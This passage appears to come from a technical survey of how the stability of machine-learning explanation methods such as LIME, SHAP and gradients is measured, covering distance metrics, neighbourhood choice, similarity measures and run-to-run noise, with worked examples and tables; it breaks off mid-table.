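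Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a control that assigns importances at random. They used three datasets, covering 1,000 bank clients, 18,876 defendants and 48,842 people with known incomes. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, then explained their predictions for 100 test instances and 50 perturbed copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, and they reported that it outperformed the other methods by 12.7% on average.

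Every method had a lower median on the input measure than on the other two. This difference is only weak evidence about the explanations, because each measure divides by a different quantity. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the input measure is smaller than the representation measure multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. All their measurements satisfied this bound, which was on average 233% above the measured value.

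For a given pair of instances, the new denominators depend on the model and are the same for every explanation method, so all three measures rank the methods identically on that pair. The rankings can differ only because the measures take their maximum at different neighbours or weight instances differently in an overall score.

### A worked example

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the instance moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1). If Shapley values are computed with absent features set to zero, either feature alone gives a product of zero, so the feature added second contributes the whole product. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half, so the Shapley values go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55). The gradient, (x₂, x₁), goes from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1).

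The instance changes by 0.1. The Shapley explanation changes by √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071, so its absolute ratio is 0.71. The gradient changes by 0.1, so its ratio is 1, and the Shapley values are more stable by this measure. In relative terms, both Shapley values rise by 10%, a change of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141, while only one entry of the gradient rises by 10%, a change of 0.1. The relative change in the instance is also 0.1, so the relative input ratios are 1.41 for Shapley and 1 for the gradient, and the gradient is more stable by this measure. The Shapley values had the lower absolute ratio partly because they were smaller to begin with.

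This is a single step, whereas the published measures take the largest ratio over a neighbourhood. Those maxima can be worked out exactly here:

| Largest ratio within a distance of 0.1 | Shapley | Gradient | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around (1, 1), absolute | 1.04 | 1 | Gradient, barely |
| Around (1, 1), relative input | 2.07 | 1 | Gradient |
| Around (1, 1), relative output with ε_min = 0.001 | 1.41 | 100 | Shapley |
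| Around (0.5, 0.5), absolute | 0.54 | 1 | Shapley |
| Around (0.5, 0.5), relative input | 2.14 | 1 | Gradient |

When the search includes diagonal steps, the absolute and relative input ratios no longer disagree at (1, 1), but they still disagree at (0.5, 0.5). Diagonal steps increase the product faster because they raise both features.

The gradient's score of 100 comes from neighbours where x₁ is larger, x₂ is smaller and the product is still 1. The output is the same there, so the denominator drops to ε_min. The Shapley values are also the same, but the gradient changes because the model's slopes are different at those points. Relative output stability therefore rates the gradient as severely unstable even though it describes the model correctly. The representation measure could avoid this if the model's internal values also changed.

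Different measures also rank explanation methods differently on real models. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares LIME, SHAP and a method called LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers. On average across its datasets, SHAP is the most robust by the local Lipschitz measure, but LPI is the most robust by two measures that use the five most important features. Each Lipschitz value is a maximum estimated from only three noisy neighbours per instance, so the estimates are rough.

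### Local surrogate stability

Local surrogate stability takes a different approach to the problem that Agarwal and colleagues raise. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, credit the measure to Xu-Darme and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023. It treats each explanation as the slopes of a linear stand-in for the model:

$$E_x(z) = f(x) + e(x) \cdot (z - x).$$

Take an instance x, a neighbour x′ and the midpoint m between them. The measure compares what the two stand-ins predict at m and divides the difference by the distance:

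$$\max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert < \varepsilon} \frac{\lvert E_x(m) - E_{x'}(m) \rvert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

(Ayyar and colleagues print the formula without the absolute value, but a distance cannot be negative.) The explanations can differ by any amount, as long as they lead to the same prediction halfway.

For the step from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the gradients at both points predict 1.05 at the midpoint, so the score is 0. The Shapley values, used as slopes, predict 1.025 from the first point and 1.0725 from the second, for a score of 0.475. An explanation that is always (0, 0) predicts 1 and 1.1, for a score of 1. The absolute ratio ranks the three in the opposite order, with 0 for the constant explanation, 0.71 for Shapley and 1 for the gradient.

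An explanation therefore does not score well on local surrogate stability merely by staying the same. But the measure partly tests whether the attributions work as slopes, which Shapley values were not designed to do, so a poor score may reflect the type of explanation rather than instability.

Ayyar and colleagues report both measures for seven methods that explain vision transformers, a type of image classifier. On photographs of Mexican buildings, their own method, RFEM, has an average Lipschitz score of 1.76, and the worst method, Grad × Relevance, has 13.5 (standard deviation 10.6). The same two methods score 0.0019 and 0.002 on local surrogate stability. Grad-CAM has the worst score on that measure, 0.005, but its Lipschitz score is less than half that of Grad × Relevance.

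The surrogate scores may be so close together because these maps highlight image regions rather than give slopes. If a map contributes little to the surrogate's prediction, the difference at the midpoint is mostly the change in the model's own output, which is the same for every method.

### Noise between runs

None of these measures separates a method's response to a changed instance from its random variation. Gawantka and colleagues propose reporting two numbers. The first, R(x), measures repeat-run stability. One runs the method c times on the same instance, computes a 95% confidence interval for each feature's mean importance, and averages over the features. The second measures explanation stability:

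$$S(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert_\infty}{\lVert e(x') \rVert_\infty},$$

where the norm picks out the largest entry and x′ ranges over a small neighbourhood, such as changes of about 1%. In the worked example's single step, S is 0.05/0.55 for Shapley and 0.1/1.1 for the gradient. Both equal 0.091, so this measure finds no difference between the methods.

The width of a confidence interval is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs make it ten times narrower. R(x) is therefore comparable between methods only if they use the same number of runs. It describes how precisely the average explanation is known, but a user who runs LIME once gets a single explanation, which is subject to the full variation between runs. Gawantka and colleagues suggest that the rate at which the interval shrinks could measure reliability, but this rate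 is the same for any method whose independent runs have finite variance.

They developed the second number after comparing LIME, SHAP and a method called CIU on pairs of instances that differ by about 1% in one feature. They expected importances to stay between 99% and 101% of their original values, but LIME produced several outliers. They want to keep outliers from distorting the score, yet S(x) is a maximum, so a single outlier can determine it.

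*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* is concerned only with repeated runs and asks how much of a feature ranking one can trust. It treats the scores that a feature receives across runs as a distribution. For two features with distributions p and q, the separation is

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. For two bell curves of equal spread, d is 0.55 when their means are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 at two. An explanation is k-stable if its top k features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold, and k is the largest number for which this holds.

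The experiments use four tabular datasets, with 50 instances from each and 50 runs per instance. They compare LIME, SHAP, random scores and DiCE, which looks for altered instances that would receive a different prediction. The table gives results for random forests:

| Share of instances | Churn | Diabetes | Heart | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's k at least as high as LIME's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
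| LIME's k at least as high as SHAP's | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Random scores' k at least as high as DiCE's | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On Churn and Diabetes, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, so its ranking was fully separated. Comparing runs doesn't show whether similar customers or patients received similar explanations, because a method without randomness can score perfectly on this test even if its explanations change abruptly from one instance to the next.

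The value of k also depends on the model being explained. In a test on synthetic data, k fell as more features had true importances in the same range, because their scores overlapped more. At (1, 1) in the worked example, both features have an exact Shapley value of 0.5, so no ranking of them could be reliable. Their separation is 0 even though the explanation is the same in every run.

### Another property called stability

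Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stable" in a different sense. Their explanations mark each feature as selected or not. They call an explanation stable if the model predicts the same class from the selected features alone as it does after any further features are added back. In one of their examples, a classifier labels an image "goldfish" when given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranks highest. Adding one more patch changes the label to "axolotl", so the explanation is not stable.

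Checking the full property is rarely feasible, because when k of n features are selected, there are 2^(n−k) ways to add others. Xue and colleagues therefore guarantee weaker versions, one of which allows at most r added features. They smooth the classifier by averaging its predictions over copies of the instance in which each feature is kept with probability λ. The guarantee holds for r up to the gap between the two highest class probabilities divided by 2λ. If the gap is 0.6 and λ is 1/8, the limit is 2.4, so adding one or two features cannot change the prediction.

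This definition involves one instance and one explanation, and it requires the prediction to stay the same. A method that always selects only floor area has perfect explanation stability, but it fails the test of Xue and colleagues wherever adding the location changes the predicted class. Conversely, if either of two features is enough to fix the prediction, a method could select one for a given house and the other for a nearly identical house. Both explanations would pass the test, although they have no features in common.

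## When do two instances count as similar?

Every measure that compares the explanations of neighbouring instances needs a distance between those instances, and a change of units can reverse which of two pairs is closer. Honegger lists the range and standard deviation of each feature in his Seattle housing data. Two houses in such data might differ only in whether they are on the waterfront, recorded as 1 or 0, and another two only by 1,000 square feet of lot. The second pair is farther apart than the first if lot size is measured in square feet, but closer if it is measured in acres.

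| Distance | Raw units | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfront pair | 1 | 11.1 | 1 |
| Lot pair | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.0006 |

In raw units, the lot pair is a thousand times as far apart as the waterfront pair. Dividing by the standard deviations (0.09 for waterfront, 41,553 for lot size) makes the waterfront pair about 460 times as far apart as the lot pair. This choice of units can change how stable a method appears. Suppose the explanation changes by 200 thousand dollars between the waterfront houses and by 2 thousand between the lot houses. In raw units, the Lipschitz ratios are 200 for the waterfront pair and 0.002 for the lot pair, so the explanation looks unstable for the waterfront pair. In standardised units, the ratios are 18 and 83, so the explanation looks less stable for the lot pair.

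Neither scaling is neutral. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare differences count for more. The standard deviation for waterfront is small because fewer than one house in a hundred is on the water. If half of them were, it would be 0.5 and the pair would be only 2 apart. The standard deviation for lot size is large because of a few enormous lots, one of them over 1.6 million square feet. As a result, adding 1,000 square feet to the median lot of 7,617 square feet would enlarge it by 13%, but the standardised distance would be almost zero.

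Honegger does not say how he scaled the features, so anyone who wants to reproduce his correlations would have to look in his public code. The scaling could matter a great deal, because his objects include the predicted price as well as the sixteen features. If he standardised everything, the price would make up one seventeenth of the average squared distance between two houses. If he used raw units and dollars, it would make up about 99%, judging by the spread of actual sale prices. The axiom would then require little more than similar explanations for houses with similar predicted prices, which would probably favour SHAP, because completeness ties its attributions to the predicted price.

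### Categories and correlated features

Some distances come from how the data was coded. In the Seattle data, the year of renovation is 0 for a house with no recorded renovation. Such a house is 2,000 units, or about five standard deviations, from one renovated in 2000, while houses renovated in 1990 and 2010 are 0.05 standard deviations apart. Honegger notes that the year of construction would have been a better default. A house built in 1975 and never renovated would then be 25 years from the one renovated in 2000.

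Similarity is harder to define for categories without a natural order. Shapash's *Building confidence on explainability methods*, the documentation of a software library, explains predictions of who survived the Titanic and converts categories such as the port of embarkation into whole numbers. If the three ports become 1, 2 and 3, a distance based on these codes puts the first port twice as far from the third as from the second, only because of the numbering. Giving each port its own 0-or-1 feature makes all the ports equally distant, but someone still has to decide how a change of port compares with, say, ten years of age. In the Shapash example, the port's contributions have opposite signs within one passenger's neighbourhood. The coding may be partly responsible, and so may the model, which was trained on only 50 passengers.

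Correlated features make the same difference count more than once. In the Seattle data, living area is the sum of the area above ground and the basement area. An extra 500 square feet therefore changes two features, and moves the house by 0.81 in standardised units if the space is above ground and by 1.25 if it is in the basement. If living area were the only size feature, the house would move by 0.54 in both cases. Location enters three times, as zip code, latitude and longitude. Honegger removed highly correlated features before training, but all of the features above remained.

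The Mahalanobis distance corrects for scale and correlation together:

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{(x - x')^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - x')},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose that floor area and number of bathrooms have a correlation of 0.9. A house that is one standard deviation higher in both is at a distance of 1.03 from the original. A house that is one standard deviation larger but has one standard deviation fewer bathrooms is at a distance of 4.47. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance on standardised features is 1.41 for both. The Mahalanobis distance thus treats unusual combinations as far away. That is reasonable if the data should decide what counts as similar, but the model may respond to both changes in much the same way. It also needs an invertible Σ, so one of the three area features would have to go.

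### How large is the neighbourhood?

How strict a radius is also depends on how the features are scaled. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a Euclidean radius of 0.1, taken from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. This is very small for the Seattle data, where the typical distance between two random houses is about 5.7 across sixteen standardised features. Two houses within 0.1 of each other must have the same number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the same waterfront, view, condition and grade values, because the smallest possible standardised difference in any of these is more than 0.1. Their living areas must be within 92 square feet of each other and their latitudes within about 1.6 kilometres, and these limits are tighter if several features differ at once, so many houses would have no neighbours within the radius.

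In raw units, the same radius would exclude a house that is one square foot larger but admit one that is 11 kilometres further north.

A percentage change makes sense only for features with a meaningful zero, such as floor area. Gawantka and colleagues suggest changes of about 1%, which for an average Seattle house is 21 square feet of living area. But latitude has no meaningful zero for this purpose, and changing it by 1%, almost half a degree, would move the house about 53 kilometres north, beyond every house in the data. Most houses have a waterfront value of 0, so a percentage change could not alter that feature at all.

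One could instead fix the number of neighbours, for example by taking the ten nearest houses. Every house then has neighbours, but those of an unusual house may be very different from it. The astuteness experiments use a radius based on the median distance between points.

### Real houses and invented ones

When real neighbours are scarce, researchers often generate artificial ones. A random point near a Seattle house might have 3.02 bedrooms and a waterfront value of 0.004. Within a standardised radius of 0.1, the waterfront value can change by at most 0.009. A tree model that splits this feature at 0.5 would never respond to such a change, so the test could not detect any instability connected with the waterfront. Random changes to the three area features would also produce houses with floor space that is neither above ground nor in the basement.

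There are several ways to invent neighbours, and they can give different results. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* describes a study in which Pawlicki tested SHAP by shuffling feature values between instances, inserting medians and adding Gaussian noise. Shuffling had the larger effect on stability. This may be partly because replacing a house's feature value with that of another random house typically changes it by about 1.4 standard deviations, whereas noise can be as small as the experimenter likes. Each shuffled value comes from a real house, but the combination may be unrealistic. Inserting the median basement area, which is 0 in the Seattle data, leaves a house whose areas no longer add up.

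The model never learned from anything like the impossible houses, so its predictions for them are extrapolations, and a change in the explanation may have no bearing on any house that a user will ask about. But if sellers enter their own data and want to manipulate the explanation, the relevant neighbours are all the records that the system accepts, including false ones.

Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training instance with a different label for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. They choose a training instance because an artificially generated one may not be realistic. But their stability estimate in the same paper uses 30 points from the ball around the instance being explained, without checking whether those points are realistic.

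Another of their proposals could supply that check. They withhold explanations where the model has high epistemic uncertainty, meaning that it was trained on too little data of that kind. They apply this test to the instance being explained, and applying it to each neighbour as well would take little extra effort and could discard the least realistic ones. This would depend on how well the uncertainty estimate works far from the data.

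### Should neighbours have the same prediction?

Suppose a classifier labels a house "expensive" if it predicts a probability of at least 0.5 for that label. The table shows three pairs of houses under three definitions of similarity. The two houses in each pair are 0.01 apart in their features. The middle definition includes the predicted probability as a coordinate in the Euclidean distance.

| Probabilities of "expensive" | Same class required | Prediction part of the distance | Prediction ignored |
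|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | Not compared | 0.022 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | Not compared | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Bhatt and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues require the same predicted class. This excludes the first pair, even though the model treats the two houses almost identically. It keeps the third pair, whose probabilities are far apart. (Honegger's classification axiom uses the class alone.)

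The rule does help when a method explains whichever class the model predicts. With two classes, the SHAP values for "not expensive" are the SHAP values for "expensive" with the signs reversed. Between instances with predicted probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, every attribution would change sign just because the label changed. But explaining the same class for both instances also solves this problem, without excluding the pair.

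Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ignore the prediction, as do Zhu and colleagues. For complete explanations, this can demand the impossible. With d features, completeness implies

$$\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert_2 \ge \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With sixteen features, the explanations in the second pair must differ by at least 0.225, so the Lipschitz ratio is at least 22.5 for any complete method. The model causes this instability, and a complete method cannot avoid it.

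Experiments by Zhu and colleagues fit this account. They find that the Lipschitz estimate for SHAP tends to be higher where aleatoric uncertainty is higher. In those regions the classes overlap, and a small change in the features may change the prediction. They suggest giving users a counterfactual explanation in those cases, since an instance with a different label is likely to be nearby.

Including the prediction in the distance, as Honegger does for regression, avoids an abrupt cut-off at the class boundary. Shapash similarly requires neighbours to have both similar features and similar model outputs. Both approaches require deciding how much predictions count relative to features, and the Seattle prices show how easily one can outweigh the other. They also don't penalise explanations that change sharply because a trivial change in the input causes a large change in the prediction. An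 auditor would want to know about such a model, but measuring the stability of its predictions separately would reveal the problem more directly.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, account for the model's behaviour without excluding any neighbours. Their method follows a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the instance. At each step, it divides the change in the model's output among the features according to a set of weights. If the instance moves slightly, the explanation can change because the output changes differently along the line or because the weights change. Myana and colleagues bound these two effects separately and regard the first as the change a faithful method should show. In principle, this is better than a cut-off, but the bounds contain Lipschitz constants that are generally impractical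 to compute for deep networks, and changes in explanations from methods such as LIME do not separate into these two effects.

Recent papers have made quite different choices:

| Paper | Distance | Size of change | What it compares | Condition on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gawantka and colleagues (2024) | Relative change | About 1% | The instance and its whole neighbourhood | None |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | Euclidean | Up to 0.1 | The instance and 30 points in the ball | None |
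| Ayyar and colleagues (2025), surrogate measure | Norm of the difference between images | Below a chosen ε | The instance and its worst neighbour | None |
| Myana and colleagues (2026), theorem | Euclidean | Far below 1 | The instance and any slightly shifted copy | None |
| *Attribution Separability* (2026) | Not needed | None | 50 runs on one instance | Same instance throughout |

Myana and colleagues introduce the problem in terms of imperceptible changes that leave the prediction unchanged, but their theorem requires only a small Euclidean distance. The two criteria can differ, since shifting a finely patterned image by one pixel may be invisible to a viewer but produce a large Euclidean distance.

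### Neighbours of a text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small numerical change because words are discrete, so researchers usually replace a few words with near-synonyms. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) look for replacements that keep the meaning and the predicted label but change the explanation. An explanation has one number per word, so replacing words one for one, rather than adding or deleting them, keeps the two explanations the same length and allows them to be compared position by position.

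Counting the changed words is a poor measure of similarity, because replacing "always" with "never" changes only one word. Many researchers therefore use embeddings, which represent a word or sentence as a list of numbers so that expressions with similar uses lie close together. But "good" and "bad" appear in many of the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close too. A sentence embedding takes more of the context into account, but it brings in a second model whose errors affect the stability score. Using embeddings from the model under test avoids the second model, but if the tested model confuses two words, the distance between their embeddings will be small for the same reason.

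### The same gap in fairness

Research on fairness met this problem earlier. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. They write this as a Lipschitz condition:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

Here M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and d measures how different two people are for the task. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under d, and D is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1. Which people count as similar depends on d, which the theory takes as given. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose d or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be open to public discussion and revision.

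Later work tries to learn the metric from people who cannot write it down. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, assume a Mahalanobis distance with unknown weights and an arbiter who points out unfair decisions. Ilvento (2020), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies mainly on judgements of which of two people is more similar to a third, plus a few numerical judgements to set the scale.

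These procedures could settle some of the choices above. An estate agent could say whether a house is more like one with a larger lot or one on the waterfront, and enough such answers would give feature weights based on expert judgement instead of units or standard deviations. The agent's judgements may still not match how the model treats houses. If the agent considers waterfront houses a class apart but the model ignores the waterfront feature, the metric will place them far from otherwise identical houses, and large differences between their explanations will count as acceptable even though nothing in the model justifies them.

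A fairness metric would be worse for testing explanations. Suppose two loan applicants differ only in race, and the model gives one a 40% chance of approval and the other 80%. A fairness metric should assign them a distance of zero, since race should not affect the decision. A test based on that metric would require the same explanation for both applicants, so it would fail a method that correctly attributed the difference to race and could pass one that concealed it. A metric for testing explanations has to include every feature the model uses, even those it should not use.

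## When do two explanations count as similar, and how similar must they be?

Even when everyone agrees on which houses are similar, whether their explanations count as similar can depend on how the explanations are compared. Suppose a model uses three features and an explanation gives each feature's share of the total importance. Two similar houses have shares of (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) and (0.39, 0.40, 0.21), a pair of explanations we will call the near tie. Another two similar houses have shares of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), a pair we will call the clear leader.

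| Measure | Near tie | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.014 | 0.24 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9997 | 0.949 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same top feature? | No | Yes |
| Overlap of the top two features | 100% | 100% |

Cosine similarity is the dot product e·e′ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction. The near tie is the more stable pair by this measure and by Euclidean distance, because no share changes by more than 0.01. The clear leader is more stable by rank correlation or by agreement on the top feature, even though its leading feature loses 0.20. The overlap of the top two features is the same for both pairs.

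The right measure depends on how people use the explanation. If a lender tells a rejected applicant the main reason, only the top feature matters, and if the letter gives three reasons, the overlap of the top three is what counts. A seller who reads that floor area added 50 thousand to the price cares about sizes, so Euclidean distance is suitable, or the largest change in any one attribution. (Euclidean distance grows with the number of features: sixteen attributions that each move by 1 give a distance of 4.)

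Cosine similarity suits someone comparing whole profiles, such as an engineer who groups machines by why they are likely to fail. It ignores overall size. Attributions of 50,000 and 30,000 for one house and 5,000 and 3,000 for another have a cosine similarity of 1, though the Euclidean distance between them is about 52,500. Rank correlation also compares whole profiles, but gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. If the ranking uses absolute values, as is common, it also does not detect a feature switching from raising the prediction to lowering it by the same amount.

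Near ties occur in practice. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME twenty times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset. Every run had the same top two features, but only 61% of pairs of runs had the same feature first.

### One pair of explanations, nine scores

*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives an example in which a patient describes heartburn and stomach pain, and LIME explains a classifier's diagnosis by ranking the words. The researchers changed "lot" to "lots" in one place and "vomit" to "puked", then compared the explanations from before and after the changes using nine measures. The similarity was 0.90 by one measure and 0.10 by another.

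Several of these measures work on ranked lists. The Jaccard index, which Honegger used to compare classes with clusters, here measures the overlap between the two sets of words. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes the overlap of the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these with weights that fall as the lists get longer, at a rate set by a parameter p between 0 and 1. For the near tie above, RBO equals p, so the same two explanations are 50% similar with p = 0.5 and 90% with p = 0.9.

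Burger, Walter and Le then attacked LIME's explanations of DistilBERT, a small language model, on tweets averaging 11 words and symptom descriptions averaging 29. The attack replaces words with close neighbours in an embedding while keeping the predicted class the same. An attack succeeds if the similarity of the explanations falls below a threshold. They ran 50 attacks for each combination of nine similarity measures and four thresholds. The table gives the success rates for six of the measures at a threshold of 50%.

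| Measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Jaccard, weighted by LIME's scores | 0.00 | 0.02 |

LIME is completely unstable or almost perfectly stable, depending on the similarity measure used in each row. This is partly because each measure also guides the search for replacements, so the rows are based on different altered texts. A similarity of 50% also means something different for each measure. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard index of 0.5 means that a third of the words in each list are missing from the other.

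The near-total success of attacks in the top row may reflect the paper's similarity formula more than Kendall's tau or LIME. Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of items that two lists put in opposite orders. The paper describes it that way, but the printed formula counts the positions at which the lists have different words. If the last of six words moves to the front, every position changes, so the formula gives a similarity of 0. Only 5 of the 15 pairs change order, so counting pairs would give 0.67.

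Most of the other measures count a word replaced by a synonym as a lost feature, even if LIME gives the new word the same role. When "puked" replaces "vomit", for example, "vomit" cannot appear in the new explanation. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) give partial credit for a replacement according to how close the two words are in an embedding. When they rescored the successful attacks this way, the success rate on tweets at the 50% threshold fell from 0.88 to 0 for Jaccard but stayed at 0.40 for RBO with p = 0.5.

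The fall for Jaccard suggests that most of those attacks worked by swapping words without much changing what the explanation meant. It does not show that LIME resists attack, because the search targeted texts that lowered the unweighted score, and a search guided by the weighted score might find others.

The choice of measure can also change which setup looks more stable. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, ran LIME ten times on each case in several business-process records, including records of hospital patients with sepsis. They checked whether the same ten features ranked highest each time, and separately measured how much each feature's weight varied.

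| LIME on the sepsis records | Stability of the top ten | Stability of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all patients | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| A model for each number of completed steps, with features for each step | 0.33 | −0.04 |

A single model gives the less stable list of features but the more stable weights. The weight score is 1 minus the average, across features, of the weight's variance divided by its absolute mean, so it depends on the units. If every weight were ten times as large, the score of 0.36 would become −5.4. A few features with mean weights close to zero can also dominate the score.

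### How much change is too much?

No definition of explanation stability, including Honegger's axiom and the local Lipschitz estimate, sets a limit on how much an explanation may change. Burger, Walter and Le say that what counts as sufficiently different is subjective, and they report results for thresholds from 30% to 60%.

Requiring a larger drop in the similarity of the explanations can also weaken the claim that the inputs are similar. In one example, a patient complains of headaches. Replacing a single word, "pain", with "agony" reduced the similarity of the explanations to 60%. Reducing it to 30% took seven replacements and produced the phrase "strived taking over-the-counter agony relievers".

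Researchers also have to combine the results for many instances into one overall judgment. Suppose three methods explain a model's predictions for 100 houses, and for each house we record how much each method's explanation changes when the house's features change slightly.

| Method | Movement | Worst case | Average | Share within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 for every house | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0% |
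| B | 0.01 for 80 houses, 0.15 for 20 | 0.15 | 0.038 | 80% |
| C | 0.04 for 95 houses, 0.50 for 5 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 95% |

Method A has the best worst case, B has the best average, and C has the largest share of houses within the limit. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 increases A's share from 0% to 100%. The percentage of instances within a limit is therefore not very informative unless the researcher can justify the limit, or at least shows how the percentage changes with it.

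### Variation between runs

Random variation between runs gives one principled lower limit on the threshold for calling two explanations different. If explanations from two runs on the same house differ by 0.02, a difference of 0.02 between the explanations for two similar houses is no evidence that the method treats them differently.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation for LIME on text. They kept the text and the classifier fixed, varied only the number of samples, from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for tweets, 84% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for film reviews. An attack on a film review that lowers the similarity to 70% therefore changes the explanation hardly more than varying the number of samples does. These figures probably overstate the variation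 at the default setting, because some of the runs used far fewer samples. Burger and colleagues also criticise Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 samples when they tested LIME with near-synonyms, because this makes LIME look less stable than it would with more samples.

For Euclidean distance, one can subtract the noise. Let ê(x) be the explanation from a single run, e(x) the average over many runs, and V(x) the variance of the scores between runs, added up over the features. If the runs are independent, then

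$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat e(x) - \hat e(x') \rVert^2 = \lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert^2 + V(x) + V(x').$$

Two runs on the same house have an average squared distance of 2V(x), so repeated runs give an estimate of the noise terms. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.0005 between runs on two similar houses and 0.0004 between runs on the same house, for either house. Noise then accounts for 0.0004 of the 0.0005. The remaining 0.0001 is the squared distance between the average explanations, so they are 0.01 apart. A typical comparison of single runs would give about 0.022. Averaging c runs for each house before comparing them divides the noise terms by c. Rank correlation and top-k overlap have no such simple correction.

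In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) counts a change in an explanation as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes between runs on the original data. Patel explains a random forest's income predictions for 120 people before and after replacing each age with the midpoint of an age band, using six ways of forming the bands. For SHAP, Patel proves that using the banded ages is the same as explaining the unchanged model for a person of slightly different age, with the ages in SHAP's reference data altered in the same way.

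SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, with median change-to-noise ratios from 2.4 to 59. LIME's did in only two. But Patel used the same random seed before and after each change, and different seeds to measure the noise. Sharing a seed cancels some of the random variation, so in the other four conditions LIME's explanations could have changed for a real reason and still stayed below the noise level.

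Whether SHAP explanations count as stable again depends on the measure. Across conditions, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in attribution with no change in predicted class. Yet the median rank correlation stayed above 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. With twelve features, the correlation is 0.979 when one feature moves two places and the two it passes each move one. A large change mainly in the attribution for age can therefore have little effect on the correlation.

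### How S-LIME chooses its number of samples

More samples reduce LIME's variation, but the user does not know in advance how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME uses a hypothesis test to decide.

LIME often reports only a few features and can choose them one at a time. At each step, it adds the feature most strongly correlated with what the chosen features have not yet explained. If two candidates have similar correlations, a new random sample may reverse their order. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. With 1,000 samples and no noise in the function, about 20% of runs chose x₃ before x₂.

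S-LIME tests each choice before accepting it. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the estimated correlations of the two leading candidates, n the number of samples, and s² the estimated variance that a single sample contributes to the difference. The choice stands if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}},$$

where Z_α is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The factor of 2 is there because the current run and a future run are both subject to sampling error. If the condition fails, S-LIME works out the p-value p_n that the observed difference does reach and starts again with

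$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

samples. For example, if 1,000 samples give a p-value of 0.20, Z is 0.84, and S-LIME needs about 3,800. Two equally important features would keep it sampling indefinitely, so the user sets a maximum. On reaching it, S-LIME runs once more without testing and returns whatever it finds, so the features it reports may not have passed the test.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 50 cases from each of two datasets, with 20 runs per case. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs.

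| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
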